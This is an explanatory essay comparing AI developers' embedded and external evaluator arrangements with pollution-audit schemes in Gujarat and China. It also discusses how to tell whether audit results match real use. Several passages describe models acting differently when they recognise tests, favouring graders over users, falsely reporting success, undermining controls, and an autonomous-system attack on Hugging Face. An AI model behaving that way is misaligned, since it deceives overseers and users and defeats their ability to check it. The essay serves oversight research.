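The two kinds of training produce almost equally good audit results, although one hardly helps users and the other halves the misconduct they encounter. In the last row, the audit result gets much worse even though the model hasn't changed. Reported PM10 in Chinese cities jumped for the same reason when the monitors became automatic. If a regulator punished developers for such a rise in measured misconduct, they would have a reason to keep their tests unrealistic.

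### Who audits AI developers, and on what terms?

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't exist yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

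Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a second arrangement, with the nonprofit evaluator METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

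METR has already published one assessment under redaction terms like these, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and indicate which of them depended on redacted evidence.

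OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named four evaluators with different tasks: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misconduct during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

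Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether training encourages this (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't do so just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

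Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, including transcripts and models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each further request for access, but Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

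Transluce itself does not consider this access employee-like. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary program but thinks it falls short of what OpenAI promised.

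Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They are also supposed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls a month later. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, these controls include monitoring whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

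### How the terms compare with the auditor experiments

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Limits on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | None, the regulator received the report |
| Gujarat, reformed system | The researchers, at random | A central fund | None, the regulator received the report |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No common standard for reporting |
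| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no payment | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce takes no payment | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal models stay private |

None of the AI arrangements has all the features that made auditors more honest in Gujarat. Accenture's contract looks most like Gujarat's old system, because the audited company selects and pays the auditor. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it also has other business with Anthropic. In China, pollution readings were lower after cities signed other contracts with their monitoring firms, and India's 2025 rules forbid such ties.

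A nonprofit evaluator that refuses payment from a company could still be rewarded with access for a lenient report, since it can't do this work without the company's permission. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

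In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extends this criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organizations that wrote an open letter calling for independent evaluators. Many of its members share funders, staff or advisers, and some of their leaders have worked at AI companies. These ties are a reason to check the evaluators' work, but they don't show that anyone has filed a lenient report. They could also make reports too harsh, because a funder that worries about AI risk might prefer alarming results.

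Goodfire's position may create a different conflict. Mowshowitz relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks like contract work. An auditor that might sell itself to the company it audits has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if it does the audit for free.

Pooled funding, as Anthropic proposes, would be closer to Gujarat's central fund, but it would have less effect if each developer still chose its own evaluator. A fund could also assign qualified evaluators to developers at random, as in Gujarat, and rotate them. Random assignment and rotation would be harder with AI, because there are few qualified evaluators and they would carry confidential knowledge from one competitor to another.

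A government auditor might not be independent either. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's center for AI testing were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If the White House wants a particular result, the testers may come under pressure, as Chinese environmental bureaus did when local governments controlled their budgets.

Researchers had proposed learning from other kinds of audit before these arrangements existed. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) compares AI auditing with audits in finance, health care, environmental protection and other fields. It found some form of accreditation wherever the audited party chose and paid an outside auditor. Accreditation isn't enough by itself, since Gujarat's auditors had certificates and still hid most violations.

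*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) distinguishes external auditors, who are hired by the organization they audit, from third-party auditors, who are not. By this definition, the White House deadline calls for external auditors. The paper also notes that auditors are themselves subject to audits, and a backcheck serves this purpose. To backcheck an AI audit, a second evaluator would need the same access as the first, because redactions can leave outsiders with too little evidence to check a conclusion.

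Regulators could also treat redactions in AI audits the way the emissions market in Surat treated missing readings, which it replaced with high values. If a developer withholds the evidence for a safety claim, the regulator could assume the worse interpretation unless a second evaluator has seen the evidence and agrees with the claim. Developers with real secrets to protect would object, as honest plants did in Surat.

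### Where AI differs from a factory

AI audits have no equivalent to satellite monitoring of pollution. Auditors learn about a model's behavior from tests, which the model receives as input, or from logs, which the developer usually holds. Outsiders can test a released model without the developer's help, as METR has done with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, but the model may still recognize the test. Outsiders also can't access models that a company uses only internally.

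Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught a recent attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face, and that the problem arose much earlier in development. A test just before release is like a pollution sample taken in the one week when a factory expects an inspector. METR has tried to address this with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses companies rather than individual models. METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for releases.

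A second objection to the comparison is that the incentives differ. A factory and its manager both gain from a low reading, but a model and its developer are separate parties. A model that deceives its developer can damage the company's work, so the developer has a strong reason to find out privately, though it may still want to publish a flattering result. In this respect the developer is more like a Chinese local government than a polluting plant. Local governments policed the plants and were themselves judged by the plants' pollution.

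Penalties also work differently for AI, because they can affect a model only through its developer. The developer can respond by training the model better, training it to pass the test, or not releasing it. The earlier calculations of how large a fine must be to make a plant run cleanly therefore apply at most to AI companies, not to their models.

AI results can also be distorted without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, but training can reward a model for pleasing whoever scores its work even if no one planned this. Apollo and OpenAI have found that models can increasingly favor a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. The statistical methods from pollution research would catch a problem that a search for a guilty engineer would miss, because they compare readings and don't require proof of motive.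 METR likewise proposes examining whether training may suppress evidence of worse misconduct, whatever the developer intended.

In other ways, a model is much easier to audit than a factory. An auditor can give the same task to 1,000 copies of a model and change one detail for half of them. Economists couldn't do this with a power plant, so they had to wait for a monitor to close or a deadline to pass. Repeating a test on a model takes computing time rather than a trip to a chimney and a laboratory analysis. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it works, although they may misinterpret what they find.

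These advantages make results more precise, but not necessarily more representative. If the auditor in the earlier example ran 100,000 tests instead of 1,000, the audited rate would almost certainly be within 0.1 percentage points of 1.7 percent, but it would still be about 5.6 points below the rate in real use. Copies help most when the auditor uses them to run different tests rather than repeat the same one.

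The comparison with pollution monitoring applies better to the people and companies around a model than to the model itself. An evaluator that depends on a developer for money or access faces much the same temptation to report favorable results as an auditor in Gujarat. Whether a model behaves differently when tested is a separate question, which even an honest evaluator can get wrong.

### What would show that audits match real use?

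The most direct evidence would be similar rates of misconduct in tests and in real work of the same kind. The evaluator should choose the real sessions, because a developer could leave out the worst ones. In the invented example, 1,000 audit cases and 1,000 real ones would easily be enough to distinguish a misconduct rate of 1.7 percent from one of 7.3 percent.

Studying rare and dangerous conduct requires far more data. If an evaluator finds no cases in 10,000 real sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03 percent (3/10,000), or 300 cases per million sessions. Apollo will check both whether tests can provoke a model into undermining its controls and whether models have tried this during internal use at OpenAI. If it finds no cases in either setting, that will be little evidence that the tests work, because tests that couldn't detect anything would produce the same result.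 Evaluators can better learn whether a test predicts conduct in real use by studying more common misconduct, such as exaggerating success.

The evaluator also has to detect misconduct equally well in both settings. Suppose a judge model catches 90 percent of the misconduct in tidy test transcripts but only 30 percent in long, confusing logs from real use. True rates of 2 percent in tests and 6 percent in real use would both appear as 1.8 percent. To correct for the difference, the evaluator could add known examples of misconduct to both sets of records and count how many the judge finds.

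An evaluator without access to real sessions can still get evidence from experiments by making the same test more realistic in several steps. If the model's behavior doesn't change as its suspicion falls, recognizing tests probably doesn't matter much. In the invented example, the rate would instead rise from 1.7 percent when the model suspects a test in 90 percent of cases to 4.5 percent when it suspects one in half of them. The evaluator would need to measure suspicion, preferably from the model's internal activity as well as its words, to know that the changes had reduced it.

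Predictions made before a model's release would be more convincing than a comparison made afterwards. An evaluator could publish the rates it expects for several kinds of misconduct, and a second party could measure the actual rates once the model is in use. They could repeat this for several models. If the predictions were roughly right, including for models that turned out to behave badly, developers and regulators would have good reason to trust the tests for those kinds of misconduct.

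Even then, a model might behave well whenever it believes someone is logging the session. The second party could check some results that don't depend on logs, such as whether the programs users received work. If the logs showed no problems but users kept finding false reports of success, the agreement between tests and logs would be weak evidence that the model behaves well.
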